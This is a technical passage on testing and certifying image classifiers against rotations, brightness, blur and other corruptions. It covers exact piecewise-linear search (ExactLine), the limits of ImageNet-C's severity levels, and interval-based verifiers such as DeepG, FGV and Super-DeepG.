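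With bilinear interpolation, the brightness of each output pixel changes continuously with the angle. Unless the software rounds the result, every angle can give a different image, so there is no finite list of images to check. Engstrom and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used bilinear interpolation in their rotation tests, so enumerating hinge angles can't replace their grids.

Rounding the interpolated values to 8 bits makes the number of images finite again, but much larger. Each output value then changes whenever it reaches a new brightness level, not only when the lookup point enters a new pixel. Suppose neighbouring pixels in a CIFAR-10 image differ by about 10 levels in each of the three colours, which gives about 30 changes per pixel travelled. The lookup points travel about 13,000 pixels in total between −30° and 30°, so there would be roughly 400,000 images instead of 4,200.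 The breakpoints would also differ between images, so the program would have to solve for them for each image. That is feasible for a few images and one parameter, though nobody seems to have done it.

### Transformations that follow a straight line

Some transformations allow an exact check without any rounding, because every pixel changes in proportion to the parameter. Brightness adds t to each value. Contrast multiplies each value by 1 + t. A simple model of haze mixes the image x with a uniform grey h, giving (1 − t)·x + t·h. In each case the image has the form

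x(t) = a + t·b

where a and b are fixed images. If we think of an image as a point with one coordinate for each colour value, x(t) moves along a straight line as t changes. Changes of this kind are of practical interest: *DeepCert* (2021), for instance, is a tool that tests and verifies classifiers of traffic signs under haze, contrast changes and blur.

Clipping turns the line into a chain of straight segments. When a pixel reaches 255, it stays there while the others keep changing, so the path bends wherever a pixel reaches its limit. These bends are easy to handle, as the next step shows.

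Horizontal shifts qualify too, even with bilinear interpolation. When an image moves sideways by a fraction s of a pixel, each output value is (1 − s) times one pixel plus s times its neighbour, which is linear in s. The images produced by shifts from −3 to 3 pixels therefore form a chain of six straight segments. Combined horizontal and vertical shifts don't qualify, because the interpolation weights then contain the product of the two fractions.

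### ExactLine

Many networks consist of layers that compute weighted sums, followed by units called ReLUs, which replace negative inputs with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. As the image moves along a straight line, the input to each ReLU in the first layer changes at a constant rate, and the ReLU's output bends only where that input crosses zero. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear along the line, meaning that its scores follow straight segments joined at breakpoints.

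ExactLine, an algorithm by Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, finds all of these breakpoints. It works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Start with a single segment from the first image to the last.
2. Compute the weighted sums of the next layer at the ends of each segment. Weighted sums turn straight segments into straight segments, so nothing in between needs computing.
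3. For each ReLU whose input goes from a at one end of a segment to b at the other, with opposite signs, cut the segment at the fraction −a/(b − a) of its length, where the input is zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new segment in the next layer, until the last.

On each final piece, every score is a linear function of the parameter. The margin is the smallest difference between the correct score and any other score. Each of these differences is also linear, so it is lowest at one end of the piece, and the same is true of the margin. The lowest margin at the breakpoints and the two ends of the line is therefore the exact minimum over the whole range. In effect, ExactLine is a grid search whose points are this network's breakpoints and the two ends of the line.

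A tiny invented network shows the difference. Let t run from 0 to 1, and let the margin be

m(t) = 1 − 15·[max(0, t − 0.4) − 2·max(0, t − 0.5) + max(0, t − 0.6)]

A grid with a spacing of 0.2 tests t = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the margin is 1 at every point. ExactLine instead computes where the input of each of the three ReLUs crosses zero. The middle one's input goes from −0.5 at t = 0 to 0.5 at t = 1, so it crosses zero at t = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The others cross at 0.4 and 0.6. The margins at 0, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1 are 1, 1, −0.5, 1 and 1, so the network fails at 0.5. Since the margin is linear between these points, it is negative from about 0.467 to 0.533.

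ExactLine can therefore measure the width of every failing interval. For brightness and contrast on ReLU networks, these measurements would show directly how often failures fit between grid points.

Clipping a value x to the range from 0 to 255 needs no special treatment, because it can be written as the difference of two ReLUs, max(0, x) − max(0, x − 255). A tester can add these ReLUs as an extra layer in front of the network, and ExactLine then finds the bends from clipping along with all the others.

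Sotoudeh and Thakur demonstrated the method on ACAS Xu, a small network that advises an aircraft how to avoid a collision. When they varied the distance to an oncoming plane, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a region of "weak left" advice. Evenly spaced samples along the same line had missed it. The inputs were flight data rather than images, but the example shows that a real network's output can change between grid points without the grid search detecting it.

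### How many pieces there are

In the worst case, a network with l layers of d ReLUs each can have on the order of d to the power l pieces along a line. Most ReLU inputs don't change sign along a given line, though, so actual counts are far lower. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran ExactLine on lines from a black image to each CIFAR-10 test image, which is the same as raising the contrast factor from 0 to 1. Three convolutional networks of increasing size had on average 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces per line, excluding some outliers. On the largest network, a grid of 101 equally spaced contrast factors would have about 140 pieces between neighbouring points. Most of the bends between pieces are probably slight, and only a few could hide a failure, but those few can't be identified from the network's outputs at the grid points.

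Networks trained to resist small pixel changes had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in the image, so an exact check should take less time on them.

ExactLine took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 ReLUs. On large ImageNet networks it took over an hour, mostly because of very large max-pooling layers, which keep the highest value in each small window. These layers are slow because the algorithm has to find every point on the line where a different value becomes the highest. Storing the intermediate results for thousands of breakpoints can also take hundreds of gigabytes, so the program splits the line into shorter parts when memory runs low.

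The greater obstacle today is that ExactLine needs every layer of the network to be piecewise linear. Vision transformers usually use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, and their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the image, so their scores follow curves between any two points. ConvNeXt is convolutional but also uses smooth activation functions. ExactLine therefore suits older ResNets and small networks designed for verification better than the large models of 2025 and 2026.

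ExactLine is also limited to one parameter. Varying brightness and contrast together moves the image across a plane instead of along a line, and the pieces become polygons. Sotoudeh and Thakur left inputs with more dimensions to future work. A tester can still run ExactLine along many parallel lines, such as every brightness at each of 41 contrast factors, but the images between those lines remain unchecked.

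### Why rotation doesn't qualify

Rotating an image moves it along a curve in pixel space, because the lookup points travel on circles and bilinear interpolation multiplies horizontal and vertical weights that both depend on the angle. The images on the straight line between an upright image and the same image rotated by 10° are quite different from the rotations in between. The midpoint of the line is a double exposure, with both versions at half strength, whereas a 5° rotation shows one sharp object.

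ExactLine would report the exact worst case among the double exposures, but this doesn't prove anything about the rotations in between. Using more angles brings the chain of straight lines closer to the curve, but a small gap always remains, and the margin could become negative there. Ruling that out requires a bound on how far the rotated image can be from the line.

### What the computer actually computes

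The argument behind ExactLine assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only about seven digits in the usual 32-bit format. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 in this format gives 100,000,000. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. The order of the additions can change the result, and different processors and programs add in different orders.

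Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that their program uses floating-point numbers, so its breakpoints may be slightly out of place, but they found these errors small and unlikely to matter. Floating-point error has, however, produced wrong results in other verification. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to a trained network that contradict the robustness results of a verifier that is supposed to be exact in every case.

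Careful rounding inside the verifier solves only part of the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between a proof about the network's ideal, full-precision output and a proof about the output that a deployed computer produces. They built networks whose behavior changes with the order or precision of the additions, and such networks could cause every verifier they tested to give wrong results. Research on the problem continues, as in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

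Enumerating a finite list of images accounts for rounding errors, because the tester runs the real program on each image. But the results hold only for that set-up. A different graphics processor, or even a different number of images per batch, can change the order of the additions and therefore the last digits of the scores.

In an ordinary network, those last digits can change the answer only when the margin is almost zero. A tester can therefore count an image as safe only if its lowest margin exceeds a small tolerance, chosen by comparing scores across the machines that will run the network. This doesn't work for a network designed to exploit rounding, because changing the order of the additions can change its scores by any amount.

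## What do five severity levels of a corruption leave out?

Most researchers use a ready-made grid for blur, fog, noise and similar image corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which is still in use in 2026. The dataset contains the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet altered by 15 types of corruption, each at five strengths called severity levels. Testing a model on one of these corruptions amounts to a grid search over one parameter, the strength, with five grid points.

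### The settings behind the levels

A severity level is only a label for a setting in a program. The settings below come from YAMLE, a machine-learning package that includes an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code. They apply to images wider than 64 pixels, and colour values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Corruption | Setting | Unchanged | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
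| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Brightness | amount added | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Contrast | factor | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| JPEG compression | quality | none | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Fog | amount | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Only brightness has equal steps. The noise grows by a factor of about 1.5 at each level, so its steps widen from 0.04 to 0.12. For contrast, the widest gap comes before level 1, which removes 60% of the contrast. A classifier could fail when only 30% is removed, and ImageNet-C would not reveal it.

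Fog has the same gap, though the table hides it. The program adds c times a cloudy pattern p to the image x and rescales the result. If the brightest value in the image is 1, the outcome is

(x + c·p)/(1 + c) = (1 − t)·x + t·p, where t = c/(1 + c)

The share of fog in the picture, t, is 60% at level 1, 67% at level 2, 71% at levels 3 and 4, and 75% at level 5. None of the five levels tests thin fog. Levels 3 and 4 have equally thick fog and differ only in a second setting, which controls how patchy the fog is.

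Some corruptions change in kind as well as strength from one level to the next. Elastic transformation, which stretches and warps the picture, moves its reference points by up to 45 pixels at level 2 on an image 224 pixels wide, but by less than 5 pixels at levels 3 to 5, which add a fine ripple instead. Saturation, one of four extra corruptions, multiplies the colour intensity by 0.3, 0.1, 2, 5 and 20 at levels 1 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 therefore weaken the colour and levels 3 to 5 strengthen it, so the unchanged picture lies between levels 2 and 3.

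Measurements on other sets of corruptions show similar irregularities. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports a score for each level that generally falls as the corruption gets stronger. For white noise, the score falls fairly evenly from 30.2 to 20.5. For one saturation change, it drops from 50.0 at level 1 to 18.3 at level 2, and then only to 10.6 by level 5. For a fault in the camera's black level, it rises slightly, from 17.5 at level 1 to 17.6 at level 2.

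### Average error and worst level

Hendrycks and Dietterich summarize a network's results for one corruption by adding up its error rates at the five levels, E₁ to E₅, and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

A network's main score is its average over all 15 corruptions. A ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, so it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

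Corruption error is designed to measure average performance, so two networks with the same score can differ greatly in the worst case. Suppose network A has error rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% at the five levels, and network B has 30% at every level. Their corruption errors are equal, but at the worst level A fails on 50% of the images and B on 30%. If each image is instead scored at its own worst level, B's accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 70%, depending on how much the failures at different levels overlap.

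Researchers also disagree about which levels to use. *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) uses a common benchmark that applies all 15 corruptions only at level 5. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because it often obscures the object. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but a failure at level 5 is weak evidence against a classifier if a person couldn't recognize the object either.

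### Do failures persist at higher levels?

Testing level 5 alone would be enough if every image that fails at some level also failed at all the stronger ones. A tester can check this without any extra forward passes, because

images that fail at some level = images that fail at level 5 + images that fail earlier but pass at level 5

If 40% of images fail at level 5 and 46% fail at one or more levels, then 6% fail at a weaker level but not at level 5. Nobody seems to have published this figure for ImageNet-C, although anyone who has run the benchmark and saved the predictions for each image could compute it.

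The available evidence suggests that recoveries do happen, as in the irregular brightness failures that Pei and colleagues found. There is similar evidence in Hendrycks and Dietterich's second dataset, ImageNet-P, which contains short sequences of more than 30 frames. In most sequences, each frame is a slightly changed copy of the one before. On the sequences that change scale, a ResNet-18 gives different answers for neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or nearly five times in 30 steps. A network that failed once and then kept giving the same wrong answer would change its answer only once. Some of the ResNet-18's changes are from one wrong answer to another, so there are fewer recoveries than changes, but the number of recoveries is unlikely to be zero.

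*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a related effect when it grouped images by whether the model was right before any corruption. As severity rose, support for the correct option fell further on the images the model had got right and rose on those it had got wrong. The paper attributes the gains to instability, since stronger corruption can accidentally push a wrong answer towards the right one. These results are averages over groups of images, so they don't show how many images fail at a middle level and then recover.

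For noise, even a complete count of recoveries would be hard to interpret. The program draws a new random pattern for each level, so an image that fails at level 3 and passes at level 4 may have failed only because of the particular pattern drawn at level 3. A cleaner test would draw one pattern per image and multiply it by each of the five strengths.

### Settings that a tester can exhaust

In YAMLE's code, six of the 15 corruptions involve no randomness: defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Several of these can produce only a few different results.

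JPEG quality is a whole number from 1 to 100. ImageNet-C uses five of the 19 qualities in the range from severity level 1 to level 5. Testing all 100 qualities on the 50,000 validation photographs takes 5 million forward passes, or 83 minutes at an assumed 1,000 images a second.

Pixelation shrinks the picture to a whole number of pixels and enlarges it again. A picture 224 pixels wide can shrink to any of 79 widths between level 1 (134 pixels) and level 5 (56 pixels), but the five levels test only five of them. Two of those five, 112 and 56 pixels, are unusual because they are exactly a half and a quarter of the original width, so every block averages a whole number of pixels. At 113 pixels, block edges fall inside pixels. A network could cope with widths that divide the original evenly and fail on the others, as happens with whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts.

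In this program, defocus blur changes in steps as its radius r increases. It averages the pixels whose centres lie within a disc of radius r, then slightly softens the disc's edge. The set of pixels changes only when r² reaches a number of the form a² + b², where a and b are whole numbers. With the softening that levels 2 to 4 share, there are 21 different discs from radius 4 to radius 8. ImageNet-C tests three of them, with radii 4, 6 and 8.

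Before pixel values are rounded, contrast and brightness vary continuously, so no short list of strengths covers them all. For ReLU networks, however, exact search along straight paths covers every strength, including those in the large gap between the original image and contrast level 1.

### Settings that a tester can only sample

The other nine corruptions have a random part. Motion blur has a random direction, frost uses a random section of a photograph of ice, and fog has a random cloud pattern. Noise is the most extreme case, because Gaussian noise adds a separate random value to each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

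ImageNet-C contains one noise pattern per photograph and level. If a network fails on a photograph under 10% of the patterns at some strength, a test with one pattern misses the failure 90% of the time, and a test with ten misses it 35% of the time. Testing more strengths helps little if each still has only one pattern.

A tester can fix the noise pattern z and vary only the strength s. The image x + s·z then moves along a straight line as s grows, apart from clipping. This lets the tester check every strength exactly for that pattern, on the same kinds of network as before. The same method works for fog with a fixed cloud pattern, with the share t in place of s. In both cases, the result applies only to the pattern tested.

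Asking for the worst pattern makes little sense for Gaussian noise, because its values have no upper limit. The noise has a tiny but positive probability of turning a photograph of a dog into one of a truck. A more useful quantity is the probability that a random pattern causes an error.

### Covering the whole range of strengths

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replaced the five levels with random settings from the full range of each corruption. They also changed the scale. A fixed setting affects different pictures differently (extra brightness can reveal the object in a dark picture and wash it out in a bright one), so they measured the visible damage to each corrupted image instead. Their measure is

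damage = max(0, 1 − VIF)

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. A damage of 0 means no loss of quality and 1 means that nothing recognizable is left.

To compare the test sets, they divided this scale into 40 bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C has five times as many images per corruption as their own test set, but covers much less of the scale:

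| Corruption | ImageNet-C | Random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

Random settings also leave gaps when the damage rises steeply with the setting, as it does for shot noise.

The missing strengths affect which network looks better. ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian-noise images with damage below 0.5, so its scores mostly reflect heavy noise. One of two ResNet-50s trained on stylized images is more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but the other has higher average accuracy over the full range. Another pair of networks is nearly equal on ImageNet-C but differs over the full range.

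Shen and colleagues also collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted images from 7,718 participants. None of the 21 networks matched human accuracy over the full range of damage, and the gap was largest for blur. Three networks beat people on Gaussian noise, but only where the damage was above 0.85.

This method measures average accuracy well, but it can't find off-grid failures on individual images. For each corruption it uses 50,000 test images, roughly one per ImageNet validation photograph, so most photographs can appear at only a few strengths. It also fits a curve that can never rise as the damage increases, which removes random bumps but would also hide a real recovery in accuracy.

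*Continuously Changing Corruptions*, a benchmark from *RDumb* (2023), tests methods that keep adjusting a network to the images it receives. In its image streams, one corruption gradually gives way to another, as when fog turns to rain. The streams are ten times longer than earlier ones, and they revealed that Tent, a well-known adaptation method, eventually collapses, which shorter tests had missed. *RDumb++* (2026) still uses the benchmark, with streams of a million images each and 9 million images in total. Despite the benchmark's name, its corruption strengths come from a grid, though a finer one than ImageNet-C's. Shen and colleagues point out that each parameter takes one of 20 preset values.

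*CNS-Bench*, a more recent benchmark by Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), covers changes that are hard to imitate by editing pixels, such as heavy snow or a cartoon style. The team generated pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with an image-generating model. For each class and each of 14 changes, they trained a small add-on to the model and could increase its effect gradually by multiplying its weights by a scale s. The released dataset has 192,168 images at five strengths plus the unchanged versions, and anyone can use the add-ons to generate strengths in between.

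Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can depend on the corruption's strength. For the painting style, a plain vision transformer did better than the other architectures at a low strength and worse at high ones. The researchers also recorded each image's failure point, the lowest tested strength at which the classifier is wrong. Under snow, the failure points are spread across the range of strengths. In the cartoon style, most are near s = 1.5, perhaps because the classifiers then choose the ImageNet class "comic book". A coarse grid would show only that this sudden failure lies somewhere between two levels. The failure point also doesn't show whether the classifier is right again at higher strengths.

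### Chains of corruptions

Real photographs often have several corruptions at once, and the number of combinations grows quickly. ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at five levels make 75 operations, which give 75 × 75 = 5,625 chains of two and 421,875 chains of three. At 1,000 images a second, testing the whole validation set on every chain would take just over three days for the pairs and eight months for the triples.

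Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, searched a larger space. They used 10 colour and sharpness changes, most at 20 or 30 strengths, which gave 211 operations. These can form 9.4 million chains of three and 418 billion chains of five. For CIFAR-10 they used 190 of the operations, which still gives 248 billion chains of five. Testing all of those on the 10,000 test images would take about 7,800 years at 10,000 images a second.

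They therefore tried two kinds of search. Random search tests random chains and keeps the most damaging one. Evolutionary search starts with 10 random chains and builds each new generation from the previous one by favouring the chains that reduce accuracy most, joining parts of two chains, and randomly replacing about a tenth of the operations.

| Task | Operations per chain | Unchanged | Random search | Evolutionary search |
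|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 99.3% | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.6% | 72.4% | 56.5% |
| Face detection | 3 | 87.8% | 78.9% | 70.5% |
| Face detection | 5 | 87.8% | 51.6% | 17.4% |

Evolutionary search did better in every row, but the CIFAR-10 comparison isn't quite fair because random search tested 1,000 chains, while the evolutionary result is the best of three runs with about 1,000 chains each. The MNIST comparison is better evidence because random search tested 10,000 chains and evolutionary search at most about 6,000. The evolutionary results on CIFAR-10 and on face detection with five operations have standard deviations of 13 to 15 points, so a single search may stop far from the worst chain.

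These accuracies all come from applying one chain to the whole set of images. Choosing the worst chain for each image could only lower them. But the search does not ensure that a person could still recognize the transformed images. Volpi and Murino noticed that the face detector tended to fail when features such as the nose had disappeared, and it seems harsh to count all of those cases as errors.

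One training method repeatedly ran evolutionary search during training and added the damaging transformation chains it found. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under a new evolutionary search from 56.5% to 91.3%, while training on random chains raised it to 86.2%. A different search might still find chains that lower either network's accuracy further.

### Proving a whole range of strengths

For a single corruption without randomness, a proof can replace the grid search. Haze and contrast changes, two of the corruptions DeepCert covers, are the easy cases because the image moves along a straight line in pixel space as severity increases.

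Some forms of blur are just as easy. Suppose that a horizontal blur replaces each pixel with the weighted sum

t·(left neighbour) + (1 − 2t)·(the pixel itself) + t·(right neighbour)

At t = 0 the picture is sharp, and at t = 1/3 each pixel is the average of three pixels. Every weight changes in proportion to t, so the pictures at intermediate strengths lie on a straight line between these two.

Gaussian blur is harder because its weights change nonlinearly with the width σ of the blur. In one dimension, the weight of the central pixel is about 0.399/σ once σ is at least 1 pixel, so it falls from 0.399 at σ = 1 to 0.199 at σ = 2. A straight line between those values gives 0.299 at σ = 1.5, but the true weight is 0.266. As with rotation, a proof about the straight line would not cover the actual blurred images.

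The remedy is to divide the range of widths into short intervals and allow for the error in each. Between σ = 1 and σ = 1.1, the straight line stays within 0.001 of the true central weight. A verifier can bound the error of every weight and then prove that the margin stays positive for all images within those bounds. The bounds include some images that no Gaussian blur could produce, and a failure on one of those would block the proof. Shorter intervals include fewer such images but require more runs of the verifier.

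## How do proofs over parameter intervals close the gaps?

Rotations and fractional shifts need the same treatment as Gaussian blur, because the transformed image moves along a curve. A verifier takes a short interval of angles and tries to prove that the classifier is right at every angle in it. Neighbouring intervals share an endpoint, so if every proof succeeds, no angle is left out. The leading programs all work roughly like this:

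1. Split the parameter range into intervals, for example 60 intervals of 1° for rotations of up to 30° either way.
2. For one interval, compute a simple set of images that contains every rotated image in that interval. This set is the enclosure.
3. Push the enclosure through the network layer by layer, which gives a lowest and a highest possible score for each class.
4. Subtract the highest possible score of each wrong class from the lowest possible score of the correct class. If every result is positive, the margin is positive throughout the interval.
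5. Repeat this for the other intervals, and certify the image only if all of them succeed.

If the correct class scores at least 4.1 on every image in the enclosure and no other class scores above 3.6 on any of them, the margin is at least 0.5 on all of them, including every rotated image. As with blur, the enclosure also contains images that the transformation can't produce, and the methods differ mainly in how many of these they include.

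### Boxes forget that pixels move together

The simplest enclosure is a box with one dimension per pixel, which gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value and allows every combination. It is quick to compute but very loose. Suppose a thin white stroke slides sideways from one pixel to the next. After a fraction t of the move, the first pixel has brightness 1 − t and the second has brightness t. A unit in the network that adds the two always gets 1, but the box bounds each pixel separately between 0 and 1, so it allows any sum from 0 to 2.

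Linear bounds avoid this by keeping the parameter t in the calculation. They bound each pixel's value above and below by straight lines in t. In the example, both lines are 1 − t for the first pixel and t for the second. When the verifier adds the two pixels, t cancels and the sum is exactly 1.

The bounds also get looser at each ReLU in the network. If the input to a ReLU can be anything from −1 to 3, its output follows a line that bends at 0. The verifier can replace this bent line with a straight upper bound, 0.75·(input + 1), and a lower bound of 0. Each replacement allows some outputs that the ReLU can't produce for a given input, and this looseness accumulates over the layers.

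### DeepG on one pixel

Most later work builds on a program called DeepG. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) explain it in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, using a single pixel in an image rotated by up to 45°. DeepG finds the lower line in three steps.

First, it computes the pixel's value at a few random angles and fits the line that is as close to these values as possible on average without exceeding any of them. With the angle φ in radians, this line is 1.07 − 0.90φ. It may still exceed the pixel's value at angles that were not sampled.

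Second, DeepG bounds the largest violation. It computes a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the line and the pixel's value, then tests more angles and splits the interval where a large violation is still possible. This is the covering argument that turns a grid into a proof, applied to one pixel instead of the whole network. In the example, DeepG finds a violation of 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.

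Third, it lowers the line by the sum of the two, 0.10. The corrected line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is below the pixel's value at every angle in the interval.

| Angle | 5.7° | 11.5° | 22.9° | 28.6° | 40.1° | 45° (not sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| First line | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Corrected line | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

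The first line touches two of the samples but is too high at 45°, where it gives 0.36 while the pixel's value is 0.30. DeepG finds an upper line in the same way.

A box would have to allow at least every value from 0.30 to 0.98 at every angle. On the five samples alone, the tightest constant bounds are 0.54 apart, while the best pair of lines is 0.20 apart on average before the correction. In practice, boxes are even looser, because programs usually compute them by bounding each arithmetic operation in turn, and every operation adds some slack.

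Short intervals favour lines even more. Suppose a pixel's value has slope s, and the slope itself changes at a rate c. Over an interval of length h, a box has to allow a range of about

s·h

but two parallel lines can enclose the same curve with a gap of only about

c·h²/8

Making the interval ten times shorter therefore makes the box ten times smaller and the gap between the lines a hundred times smaller. But if a pixel's lookup point crosses from one cell of the interpolation grid to the next within the interval, bilinear interpolation can have a kink at the crossing, and the gap then shrinks only in proportion to the interval's length.

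### Many small boxes

Splitting the parameter range makes any enclosure tighter, so a verifier can use loose boxes if it uses enough of them. Semantify-NN (Mohapatra et al., 2020) treats the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. It splits the range in two ways. Explicit splitting runs a separate proof for each interval. Implicit splitting computes bounds for many small pieces of an interval, merges them, and runs a single proof for the whole interval.

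For t between 0 and 1, the product t·(1 − t), which resembles an interpolation weight, has a true range of 0 to 0.25. A program that bounds each factor separately gets 0 to 1. If it does this for ten pieces of length 0.1 and merges the results, it gets 0 to 0.30. More pieces would bring the upper end of the merged range closer to 0.25, but never below it. Explicit splitting requires a separate proof for each piece, but it can make the range in each proof as small as the tester likes.

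*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) describes Semantify-NN as strictly less precise than DeepG. The paper's own program, the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), also uses boxes but computes them quickly enough to use thousands per image. FGV is fast because the interpolation weights depend on the interval and the image size but not on the picture, so it can compute bounds on the weights once and reuse them for every image in a batch. It also skips the weights that are zero, which are typically more than 99% of the total.

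Boxes still fail on most networks, so the team also trained networks to suit them. For each training image, their method draws a random parameter value θ and forms a small interval around it. It then minimizes

κ · (loss at θ) + (1 − κ) · (loss for the worst scores that the box allows)

where κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and provability. Drawing a new θ each time spreads the training over the whole range without having to cover every interval for every image.

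The table compares two combinations of network and verifier: DeepG on networks trained with transformed images and against small pixel changes, and FGV on networks trained for FGV. The DeepG certified accuracies come from 100 test images and the FGV ones from 10,000.

| Transformations | DeepG: clean | DeepG: certified | FGV: clean | FGV: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 99.1% | 86% | 99.1% | 94.2% |
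| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels | 99.1% | 77% | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| MNIST, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness | 99.3% | 34% | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 71.2% | 65% | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° with shear up to 2% | 68.5% | 39% | 70.1% | 51.0% |

"Clean" is the accuracy on unchanged images. Training for provability helps most when several parameters vary together. In the third row, where the angle varies by up to 5°, size and contrast by up to 5%, and brightness by up to 0.01, the certified accuracy is almost three times DeepG's.

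The first row makes FGV look too good compared with DeepG, however, because DeepG's 86% evidently comes from intervals of 6°. When Cohen and colleagues reran DeepG with intervals of 1°, it certified 98%, which was every digit the network classified correctly. This took 211 seconds per digit, so the main obstacle was running time.

### Tighter shapes

Two straight lines, one above and one below, enclose a sharply bent curve poorly, so Batten and colleagues use two lines on each side. At each point, the higher of the two lower lines is the lower bound, and the lower of the two upper lines is the upper bound. The team corrects the lines much as DeepG does, then passes the enclosure to VENUS, a verifier that searches for the exact minimum of the margin over the enclosure instead of bounding it layer by layer.

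Over wide intervals, the extra lines raised the share of 50 MNIST digits proved safe from 20% to 48% for a 10° rotation and from 0% to 32% for shifts. These results are for a small convolutional network, without splitting. Proofs took an average of more than 1,000 seconds each, with a limit of 1,800 seconds.

Double lines lose most of this advantage once the range is split. For combined rotation and shear on CIFAR-10, Batten and colleagues split the range into four boxes. They proved 65.0% of the correctly classified images safe with single lines and 66.0% with double lines. DeepG proved 54.2% safe, so almost all of the improvement came from using VENUS and adding the limits on pixel values.

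### Super-DeepG

Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, keeps DeepG's enclosures but computes them much faster. DeepG fits each line by solving a small optimization problem for each pixel. The best lower line always touches at least one sample, since otherwise raising it slightly would improve it. Super-DeepG can therefore compute the candidate lines directly with a formula and keep the best.

It also replaces DeepG's step-by-step search for the largest violation with a uniform grid. If the difference between the line and the pixel's value changes by at most L per degree, and the interval is h degrees long, a tolerance of ε requires at least

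L·h/2ε

equal parts. In the CIFAR-10 rotation test, L is about 0.39 per degree, h is 1° and ε is 0.0001, which gives about 1,900 parts. For rotations of up to 10° either way, there are 20 such intervals, so the program computes about 38,000 rotated versions of each photograph. This is fast because a graphics processor handles all the pixels in parallel, and the slower network proof runs only 20 times.

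The table gives results for networks trained against small pixel changes, on the first 100 test images of each dataset. The last column is the clean accuracy minus the certified accuracy.

| Test | Interval | Clean | Certified | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.40 | 0 |
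| MNIST, shifts up to 1 pixel | 0.2 pixels | 99% | 98% | 461 | 1.34 | 1 |
| MNIST, scaling up to 2% | whole range | 100% | 99% | 4.3 | 0.06 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear up to 2% | whole range | 100% | 100% | 4.3 | 0.07 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 | 1.90 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 1% | 79% | 75% | 248 | 0.20 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, shear up to 2% | 2% | 72% | 69% | 278 | 0.18 | 3 |

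The certified accuracies are Super-DeepG's. DeepG's are the same or slightly lower, except for CIFAR-10 scaling, where DeepG certified only 69%.

Much of Super-DeepG's apparent speed-up of more than 1,200 times on CIFAR-10 rotations comes from differences in how it and DeepG were run. Super-DeepG ran on a graphics processor and DeepG on an ordinary processor. Super-DeepG's time of 1.90 seconds also relied on using only 10 sampled angles per interval, and with settings equivalent to DeepG's it took 7.58 seconds. Yang, Laurel and colleagues measured 78 seconds for DeepG on what seems to be the same test. At 1.90 seconds, Super-DeepG is about 40 times faster than that, which is still enough to make intervals of 1° practical.

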